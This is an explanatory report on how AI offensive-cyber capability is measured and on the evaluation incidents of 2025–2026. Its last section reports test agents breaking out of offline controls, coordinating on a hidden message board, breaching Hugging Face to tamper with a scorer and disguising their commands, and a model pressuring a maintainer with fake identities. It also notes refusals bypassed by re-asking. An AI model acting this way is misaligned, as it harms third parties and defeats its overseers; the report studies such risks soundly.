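The scenarios ranged from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The others were data theft with purchased passwords, the sale of stolen access, attacks that flood a service with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure facilities. Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first was that of the best AI available in October 2025, when models solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was the ability to solve every task in both benchmarks.

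At the October 2025 level, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers had included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so this result doesn't show that AI helps with most kinds of attack. The largest increase was in the amateurs' invoice fraud, where models could already collect information about a target and write personal emails. The estimates were higher still for a model that solved every task.

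The main cause of the increases varied by scenario. In some it was the number of attackers, and in others it was the chance of success or the damage per attack. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, partly because more attacks would bring more attention from the police. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. This casts doubt on the 2024 safety case template's assumption that a developer can test the weakest attackers and infer that the model is safe with the rest.

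In two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, AI at the October 2025 level appeared to reduce harm. One explanation is that an unreliable assistant slows experts down or misleads them. The apparent reduction is also partly a product of the method. Murray and colleagues found that the estimates for attackers with AI often had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowered the average even when the best guess hardly moved.

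Those estimates came from a language model. The nine human experts, out of 43 the team had approached, worked only on ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. If the other eight scenarios have the same gap, their results are much too low.

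The link between benchmarks and attacks is weak in places. The invoice fraud depends on social engineering, which neither benchmark tests. The team tied the size of ransom payments to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt a victim's files, but acknowledged that payments probably have little to do with either benchmark. Once a model solves every task, the method has no higher value to assign to later models.

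The calculations also leave out how defenders respond. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. But whether defenders can keep up was one of the main points in dispute in 2025, and the results cannot help to settle it. The calculations also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the model. Without that assumption, a developer could estimate the value of its safeguards. In the example above, AI adds $186 million a year to the expected harm. If safeguards kept the model from attackers responsible for three quarters of that increase, about $46 million would remain.

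Entirely new attacks are among the most important cases in preparing for an AGI-level system, but they are harder to include. If amateurs have never sabotaged a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it can't give a useful estimate. Someone would have to guess the number of attacks directly, which is impossible for an attack nobody has thought of.

### False precision and hidden guesses

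Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to putting probabilities on AI risk applies here, because much of a figure such as $102 million is guesswork, even though it looks like a measurement. Murray and colleagues reached their estimate of 10 ransomware groups by starting with an assumed 700 gangs that rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that 200 of these were the right size, that 40% of the 200 targeted companies of this kind, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the groups that did so broke in through a software flaw. Their estimates range from 1 to 40 groups.

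Better data would help, but some of the available data is almost unusable. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. If 3,000 criminals were responsible, each would have made about 160,000 attempts, so the source was probably counting something like every malicious email.

The experts were also inconsistent. One gave an estimate for attackers with AI at a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Some experts whose views were far from the group's gave suitably wide ranges, but others were almost as certain as their colleagues. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

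They still defend publishing them, and rightly, because specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks $102 million is absurd can dispute the 700 gangs or the 29%. A rating of High is much harder to argue with, though it depends on similar guesses about who would use the model, how much it would help them and what harm would follow. When OpenAI decided it could not rule out High, it must have made some judgement about how likely High was and how much an error would matter.

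The method is better suited to comparing models, safeguards or stages of an attack than to predicting next year's losses, because errors that affect both sides of a comparison equally cancel out. If there are actually 40 groups in the three-step example instead of 10, the estimated harm is $410 million without AI and $1.15 billion with it, but AI still multiplies the harm by 2.8. But comparisons still depend on the experts' guesses about AI's effect.

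### Thresholds that someone could measure

Some developers had already put numbers in their thresholds. Jackson and colleagues found that the AI company Magic would act if a model made it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to discover zero-days or break critical infrastructure. This is close to the cost measure that Rodriguez and colleagues proposed. One of Meta's thresholds concerns flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. OpenAI, however, dropped its 2023 test of whether a model more than halved the time needed for key tasks, for unknown reasons.

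Most thresholds, however, depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which a company can interpret as it likes. Jackson and colleagues also object that thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs, and that many leave it unclear whether the user is a novice or an expert. They think companies focus too much on spectacular new attacks and could miss gradual improvements in ordinary ones.

Their best criticism is that many companies measure a new model's risk by how much it adds to what existing models can already do. If each of five successive models makes attackers 20% more effective than the one before, every release looks like a modest step, but by the fifth, attackers are about two and a half times as effective as at the start. Comparing each model with a world without AI, as Murray and colleagues do, would show the accumulated change. A developer deciding whether to withhold one model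 still needs to know what that model adds, while a government planning its defences needs the total.

Jackson and colleagues propose replacing cut-offs with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows how one quantity affects the probability of another. New evidence about one node updates the others. Suppose evaluators initially see a 10% chance that a model can run a complete attack, and that a model with this ability would pass a test 80% of the time, while one without it would pass 10% of the time. Passing the test would raise the estimate to 47%, and failing it would lower the estimate to about 2%. A developer could decide in advance to add safeguards whenever the estimate exceeds, say, 5%, which would give "cannot rule out" a definite meaning.

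Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, but built theirs mainly to calculate the harm from a given scenario. Jackson and colleagues want one that developers and governments could keep updating with test results, reports of attacks and expert opinion, and could also run backwards to see which capability or missing defence contributes most to the danger.

They illustrate the idea with phishing. In one experiment they cite, an automated system that researched its targets and wrote to them got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. This result would inform the node for how well AI personalises messages. For the volume of attacks, they cite an industry group that counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. The experiment is better evidence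 of AI's effect because it compares methods directly. The industry comparison starts more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and many other things changed in those five years.

Jackson and colleagues offer a sample threshold, which a model crosses if it changes attackers' methods in a way that outpaces defence, or causes "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". This wording is fairly imprecise, and they concede that it shares some of the faults they criticise in company thresholds. They present their method, rather than the threshold, as their contribution. They also warn that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products, and that a network becomes obsolete unless someone keeps updating both its structure and its numbers.

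A fully measurable threshold would have to specify the harm, the comparison and the acceptable probability. For example, a developer might commit to act if there is more than a 10% chance that a model adds over $1 billion a year to the harm from ransomware against small companies, compared with a world without AI. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer such a probability to an average. But if nine experts' estimates are weighted equally, one expert who is certain that the added harm would exceed $1 billion a year would raise the probability to at least 11% and trigger the threshold. The choice of experts could matter as much as the model's test results, so the developer being assessed should not choose them.

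No calculation can establish that 10% and $1 billion are the right limits. Jackson and colleagues call this a question for society rather than statistics, because the people exposed to the risk mostly have no say in it. In the ransomware scenario, the AI developer would set the limit and companies with 75 to 250 employees would bear the losses.

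## Spring and summer 2026: Models complete the simulated attacks

Until April 2026, no AI model had completed either of the cyber ranges that AISI uses to test multi-step attacks, so a developer could still argue that its model was good at security puzzles but unable to carry out an attack. By the end of May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed both ranges and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed one.

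### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

"The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts inside the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this involves studying the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving from machine to machine and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" has 7 steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs machinery in a power plant.

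AISI records how many steps of an attack a model completes and whether it finishes. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones and completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's first result as 2 completions in 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and added results for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview.

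| Model | The Last Ones | 95% interval | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April report | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May report | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones doubled between the two reports, but the intervals overlap from 26% to 65%. If both versions had a true completion rate of 45%, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which makes a real improvement more likely, though that sample is also small. GPT-5.5's increase from 2 to 3 successes is almost no evidence of improvement.

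The two versions of Mythos Preview caused some confusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the weaker one was an early internal checkpoint, while the stronger one was the one Anthropic gave to outside organisations in April. Because a pre-release test covers only the version the developer supplies, AISI's first report understated the capabilities of the model those organisations were already using.

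Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower in April did not show whether the model could attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers.

Both ranges were easier than most real targets. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. They also left out the initial break-in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but AISI could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

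The lack of defenders affects what a 30% success rate means. When a run fails on an undefended network, the attacker loses only time and computing power and can try again. If the runs are independent, five of them give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a network with a security team, the first failed run might set off an alarm and prevent the other four. A model with a 30% success rate could therefore be a serious threat to a small company but a minor one to a bank.

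Capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles were also becoming too easy to test the strongest models well. On AISI's expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reached a similar view of CTFs from its own results and called for test environments with active defenders. RAND also saw one model take over a system that another model had already partly compromised, which saved time and money. If a company doesn't fully clean up after an intrusion, the next one could therefore be cheaper.

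### Cyber time horizons

AISI tracks progress over time with the cyber time horizon, which is the length of cyber task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need, not the time the model takes. AISI measures the horizon on a separate suite of narrow tasks, each of which tests a skill such as reverse engineering or attacking a website. Testers timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. They then ran each model on the suite and estimated the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

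In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results on software tasks.

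The newest models are harder to place on the trend because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), compared with up to 100 million on the ranges. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but the results understate what an attacker with a larger budget could get from them.

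For defenders, the doubling time matters because it determines how much models improve while a defensive programme is under way:

*growth in horizon = 2^(length of programme ÷ doubling time)*

Over a 12-month programme, the horizon grows 2.8-fold at the November rate and 5.9-fold at the February rate. A company that designed its defences against a model with a 16-minute horizon would finish the programme facing a model with a 45-minute horizon at the slower rate, or a 94-minute horizon at the faster one. An error in the doubling time matters most for defences that take longest to put in place, because the gap between the two projections widens over time. Over three years, which a hospital might need to replace its old equipment, the horizon grows 23-fold at the slower rate and 202-fold at the faster one.

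The jump in April was larger than either rate implied. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate, but Mythos Preview was reliably completing eight-hour tasks about six months after the release of Sonnet 4.5. This comparison exaggerates the speed somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its time. Even so, the jump is a good reason to plan for a range of rates and to finish the most useful parts of a programme first.

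AISI's narrow tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack requires, and a sixfold longer horizon does not mean six times as much harm. The horizon is less suited to estimating losses than to warning defenders that they have less time than they thought.

### Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

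The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Another had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic restricted the model because finding and exploiting such flaws no longer took rare expertise, an argument similar to Rodriguez and colleagues' about the resources attacks require. It expected other developers to have similar models soon and said defenders should fix as many flaws as possible before then.

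In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days, defenders benefit from a head start. With 10 flaws in a system and 3 units of effort on each side, attackers can expect 2.1 zero-days. If defenders use 8 units before attackers use their 3, the number falls to 0.6. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and the others may be worse off if attackers study the published fixes to find the flaws.

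Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in June. On 6 October, Anthropic announced three levels of access for qualified security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. This turned an exception for one model into a standing system for deciding who may use advanced cyber abilities.

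### Was the danger overstated?

Some security experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated. In an interview for The Tech Report's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier said that many smaller models were just as capable. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on Schneier's website, points out that the security company AISLE had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. It calls for more data sharing so that outsiders can judge for themselves.

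AISLE's evidence is weaker than this suggests. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to test them), explains that AISLE showed the models the relevant code and gave them detailed hints. All eight models then recognised a fairly simple flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully identified the subtler flaw in OpenBSD. The security company Semgrep tried a harder version, giving models the right files but no hints, and none found either flaw. AISLE also did not ask its models to build working exploits.

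However, AISLE's main claim was that software could do the narrowing down and a cheap model could then do the rest. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw this way with a small OpenAI model. If the approach works for many flaws, restricting the best model does less to keep attackers from finding them. Both sides also have a commercial interest. AISLE offers a competing product and Schneier appears to be one of its advisers, while Anthropic benefits when customers believe its model is uniquely powerful.

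Results on real software were mixed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the model's launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April, 271 of which Mythos Preview had found. Curl is small and unusually well checked, so there may have been little left to find, whereas a browser is large and complicated. Most organisations' software is probably less well checked than curl.

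Distinguishing between finding a flaw and exploiting it resolves much of the disagreement. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious result on 16 to 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 1 or 2. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had completed no scenarios in February, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs.

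It is less clear whether models have made a jump in finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Separating the effect of the model from that of the money would require running both models on the same code with equal budgets. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain lies more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

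Fewer false alarms can matter a lot when experts' time is scarce. Suppose an expert needs two hours to check each reported flaw. Finding a real one takes ten hours on average if one report in five is real, but only two and a half if four in five are. An attacker who uses the same model saves the same time.

Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) found that many practitioners were calmer than governments. One researcher with early access said that for months or even years, AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle. The hard part was confirming the bugs, ranking them and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, said that most threats still did not involve AI and that ransomware gangs could already finish an attack in under an hour. But the same researcher conceded that Mythos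 Preview needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which lowers the skill an attacker needs. In May, Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to find an unknown flaw and planned to exploit it on a large scale.

The practitioners are right that finding flaws was not the main bottleneck for defenders, but that makes the situation less new, not safer. If organisations already had more known flaws than they could fix, a model that turns flaws into working exploits more easily would be most dangerous to those with the longest backlogs. The sceptics' best evidence, that older models could find many of the same flaws, is a reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique and that restricting it would achieve much, but not a reason to delay patching.

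### The open-weight gap

Restricting a model protects people only until attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimates that the best open-weight models perform like the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

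AISI measured the gap by matching each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar performance. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of 4 months. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of nearly 7 months. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. AISI also did little to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

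If the gap also applies to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because its figures do not show whether open-weight developers can reproduce a jump as large as the one in April. But if the estimate holds, a 12-month defensive programme that began with Project Glasswing would finish five to eight months after such a model appeared.

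Even that overstates the time available to most organisations. A hospital outside the programme depends on its software suppliers, which must first find a flaw, then write and release a fix. If this takes three months and the hospital needs another two to install the fix, it will finish in time only if the gap is at least five months, and AISI's range starts at four. Restricted access therefore suits work that defenders can complete in weeks, such as fixing flaws the model has already found, but helps little with replacing old equipment, which takes years.

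Narayanan and Kapoor had estimated in May that public models were at most a few months behind, and concluded that restrictions could help only in the short run. AISI's measurements support their estimate of the gap. The measurements also support Anthropic's view that defenders should get the best models first, since defenders can have better tools than attackers until public models catch up. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, the best closed model would have a time horizon 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model's. Defenders keep this advantage only if developers continue to give them each new model early and they can put it to use.

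Attackers who use open-weight models also avoid some other safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times. The developer cannot ban a user or watch for misuse when the model runs on someone else's computer. The models are also cheap to run. A full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. More runs help if the model sometimes succeeds by luck, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

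### 832 banned accounts

As models became too capable for the tests, evidence from real misuse raised doubts about the categories on which the tests were based. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

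The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to their skill. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. An analyst might once have suspected that anyone using 16 techniques was an experienced group, but a beginner with an AI system can now use as many. The number of techniques was also only weakly correlated with the risk score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation.

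A count of techniques would not have singled out GTG-1002, the state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code for espionage. It used 30 techniques. Dozens of accounts with medium scores each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. But GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 because it had built a system in which the model linked the stages of an attack and chose what to do next. ATT&CK had no entry for this. Its categories covered every action in the study, but not whether a person or a model was choosing the actions. A test that checks ATT&CK techniques one by one would likewise not measure whether a model can link them, but a range like The Last Ones does.

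The risk score adds points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The usual risk formula multiplies its factors, which would give a score of zero to an attacker who has built working malware but has no known victim. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that such a case would still attract attention. Adding is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate, but the scores don't predict harm, so they cannot replace the estimates of attempts, success and damage that Murray and colleagues used.

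The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also studied only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and attackers who use a model for many steps leave more detail. The data don't measure how common such attackers are among all criminals, many of whom use other companies' models or none.

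Anthropic's summary says that attackers are using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations, but the full study found that the overall pattern stayed stable over the year, with a slight shift towards later stages. Two thirds of the accounts used AI to write malware, which is preparation, and only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, the step from one machine to others inside a network. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for all accounts, though some of the difference arises because the scoring gives extra weight to such activities. The study supports building more tests of the later stages, mainly because the most dangerous group used AI there.

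Anthropic proposed new ATT&CK categories for autonomous behaviour and was discussing changes with MITRE.

### Real systems without planted flaws

Besides lacking defenders, the simulated networks contained flaws that their designers had planted, so a solution always existed and someone already knew it. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a new benchmark meant to avoid this limitation. Its challenges use real phones, routers, databases and other software with their normal protections in place, and nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look.

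Each challenge has three parts. The environment is the system under attack, such as a particular phone with particular apps. The objective is a fixed result, such as reading the phone's contacts, and the model proves it has succeeded by recovering a hidden value. The configuration is what the model starts with, including its tools, access and budget. Every model gets the same three parts but can choose its own method of attack. This makes results comparable, unlike lists of flaws found in real software, where one team may have searched longer or picked an easier program.

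Because the challenges are realistic, nobody knows how hard each one is, or even whether it has a solution. Irregular therefore predicts their difficulty and rates them as Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. The prediction uses features such as the programming language, how thoroughly others have already searched the code, how often people have found flaws in it, how strong its protections are and how many flaws the model will probably have to combine. For a phone or router, Irregular starts with the score for the most similar piece of software, such as a browser, and adjusts it for the device, the objective and the attacker's entry point.

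After the tests, Irregular compares these predictions with what the models did. If models solve several Hard challenges but fail most Medium ones, the predictions were probably wrong. One such result could be luck, so Irregular judges a model's ability across the whole suite. Using the same runs to measure the models and correct the scale risks circularity, but this problem shrinks as the number of challenges and models grows.

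Failure is also harder to interpret than on a simulated network, because a model that doesn't get into a fully updated phone may lack the skill or may have had no way in. Irregular partly addresses this by giving credit for partial progress. It places markers in the system that a model could see only by getting past a protection. For instance, a phone's browser should not be able to find out which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs one with a distinctive name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a real flaw, even if it never reaches the objective. Experts review the less obvious cases with help from an AI system, which they check against their own grading.

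In early tests, some models completed challenges, while others found flaws but failed to use them. One model combined several vulnerabilities to reach private information on a mobile device. Irregular was reporting the flaws to the manufacturers. Its description of the benchmark gives no success rates and lists detection, where a model has to avoid setting off alarms, as a possible addition. FrontierCyber therefore used real flaws but did not yet include defenders.

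The benchmark also cannot easily show a trend. A challenge gets harder when a manufacturer fixes a flaw and easier when someone publishes one. Irregular therefore freezes each version of the benchmark as a "snapshot" and compares models only on the same snapshot and at the same time, because new information may come out between tests. Defenders who want to know how fast the danger is growing still need something like AISI's time horizon, which relies on simpler tasks that are nearly too easy to measure the best models.

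## July–October 2026: Cyber tests reach real systems and rules on testing tighten

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to attack it. Within weeks, Anthropic and AISI also found that models under test had acted against real people and organisations. Testing, which evaluation frameworks had treated as a way to learn about risk, was now causing harm itself.

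### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a specified software flaw to retrieve a flag. To learn what its models could do and what safeguards they would need, the company ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

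The agents were meant to work offline and alone, but during training in May, agents had already found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

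OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% of them used the board. This small share was enough to mount the attack because one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

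Most of the trouble came from tasks the agents could not solve. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some tasks that have no proper solution, because nobody can exploit the software through the specified flaw.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring software worked. Early accounts, such as Fortune (2026), had reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. But the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags within hours of setting up the board, so stolen answers would have added little. They had also read the benchmark's published paper and inferred that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. They began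 looking for ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with it, and this led to the attack. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in and could have submitted their flags days earlier.

OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident, though it also describes agents carrying on because of the scorer. Both could be true at different times. METR's explanation fits the attack itself better because it accounts for agents that kept going after they had the flag. Hiding the answers more carefully would stop an agent that wants to steal them, but it would not have removed the motive to carry on because of the scorer.

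The evidence has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent under investigation had also altered the record by disguising some of the commands it ran, though all the disguises they found were small in scale.

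The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Agents then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its models four days later, after one of its own security alerts.

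The breach is also evidence about capability. In one respect it is better evidence than AISI's ranges had provided, because the target was a working company that could respond. Yet an agent stuck on an impossible task would count as a failure in an honest ExploitGym score, even if it had helped break into that company. Testing each agent alone would also have missed how much the agents gained from working together. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments only to get information for the others.

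### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth, from January. All four happened during capture-the-flag challenges built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open.

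AISI's *Incident Report*, by contrast, covers tests in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In the worst run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who recognised the code as malicious and refused it.

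| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got past the controls | Left open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| Agents | About 1,200 on the board, 700 in the attack | Seven separate runs of four models | 10 of 122 runs |
| Main effects | Servers and private data at Hugging Face | A malicious package on 15 systems; user data copied and records deleted at one company; other break-ins | No real-world harm found |
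| How the tester found out | Security alert six days after the attack on Hugging Face | Search of old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | Security alert three days after the first action |

METR (2026) also checked its own evaluations and reported that an initial scan had found no agents hacking third parties. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari mentions a similar incident with Meta's Muse Spark.

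The behaviour occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or 8%, but the rate varied between models. The published counts imply 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The figures show that the behaviour was possible, but they are a poor basis for predicting how often it would happen elsewhere.

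Anthropic at first blamed operational problems, saying that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it took them for part of the simulation. By September the company had changed its mind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) identifies two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. When the researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real, it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

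Models differ enough in this kind of behaviour for testers to compare them. According to Kumari, Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In a separate exercise with no permitted solution, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do on a real network.

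### What tests for misuse leave out

Most cyber frameworks assess how much a model would help a human attacker. In the July incidents, the people using the models were testers trying to measure them. Refusals and misuse filters offered no protection because the testers had switched them off or reduced them, and restricting access doesn't help when an authorised user is running the model.

For unrequested action, a simple estimate would look like this:

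*expected incidents = number of runs × chance that a run goes out of scope × chance that nothing stops it*

If a developer makes 20,000 runs, one in 1,000 goes out of scope, and controls stop 90% of those, the developer should expect two incidents. A trial of 100 runs would give little warning, because there is a 90% chance that all of them would stay in scope. The developer would need about 3,000 runs that all stay in scope to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Capability scores don't measure how often runs go out of scope, but they are still relevant because a more capable model is harder to contain and does more damage if it gets out.

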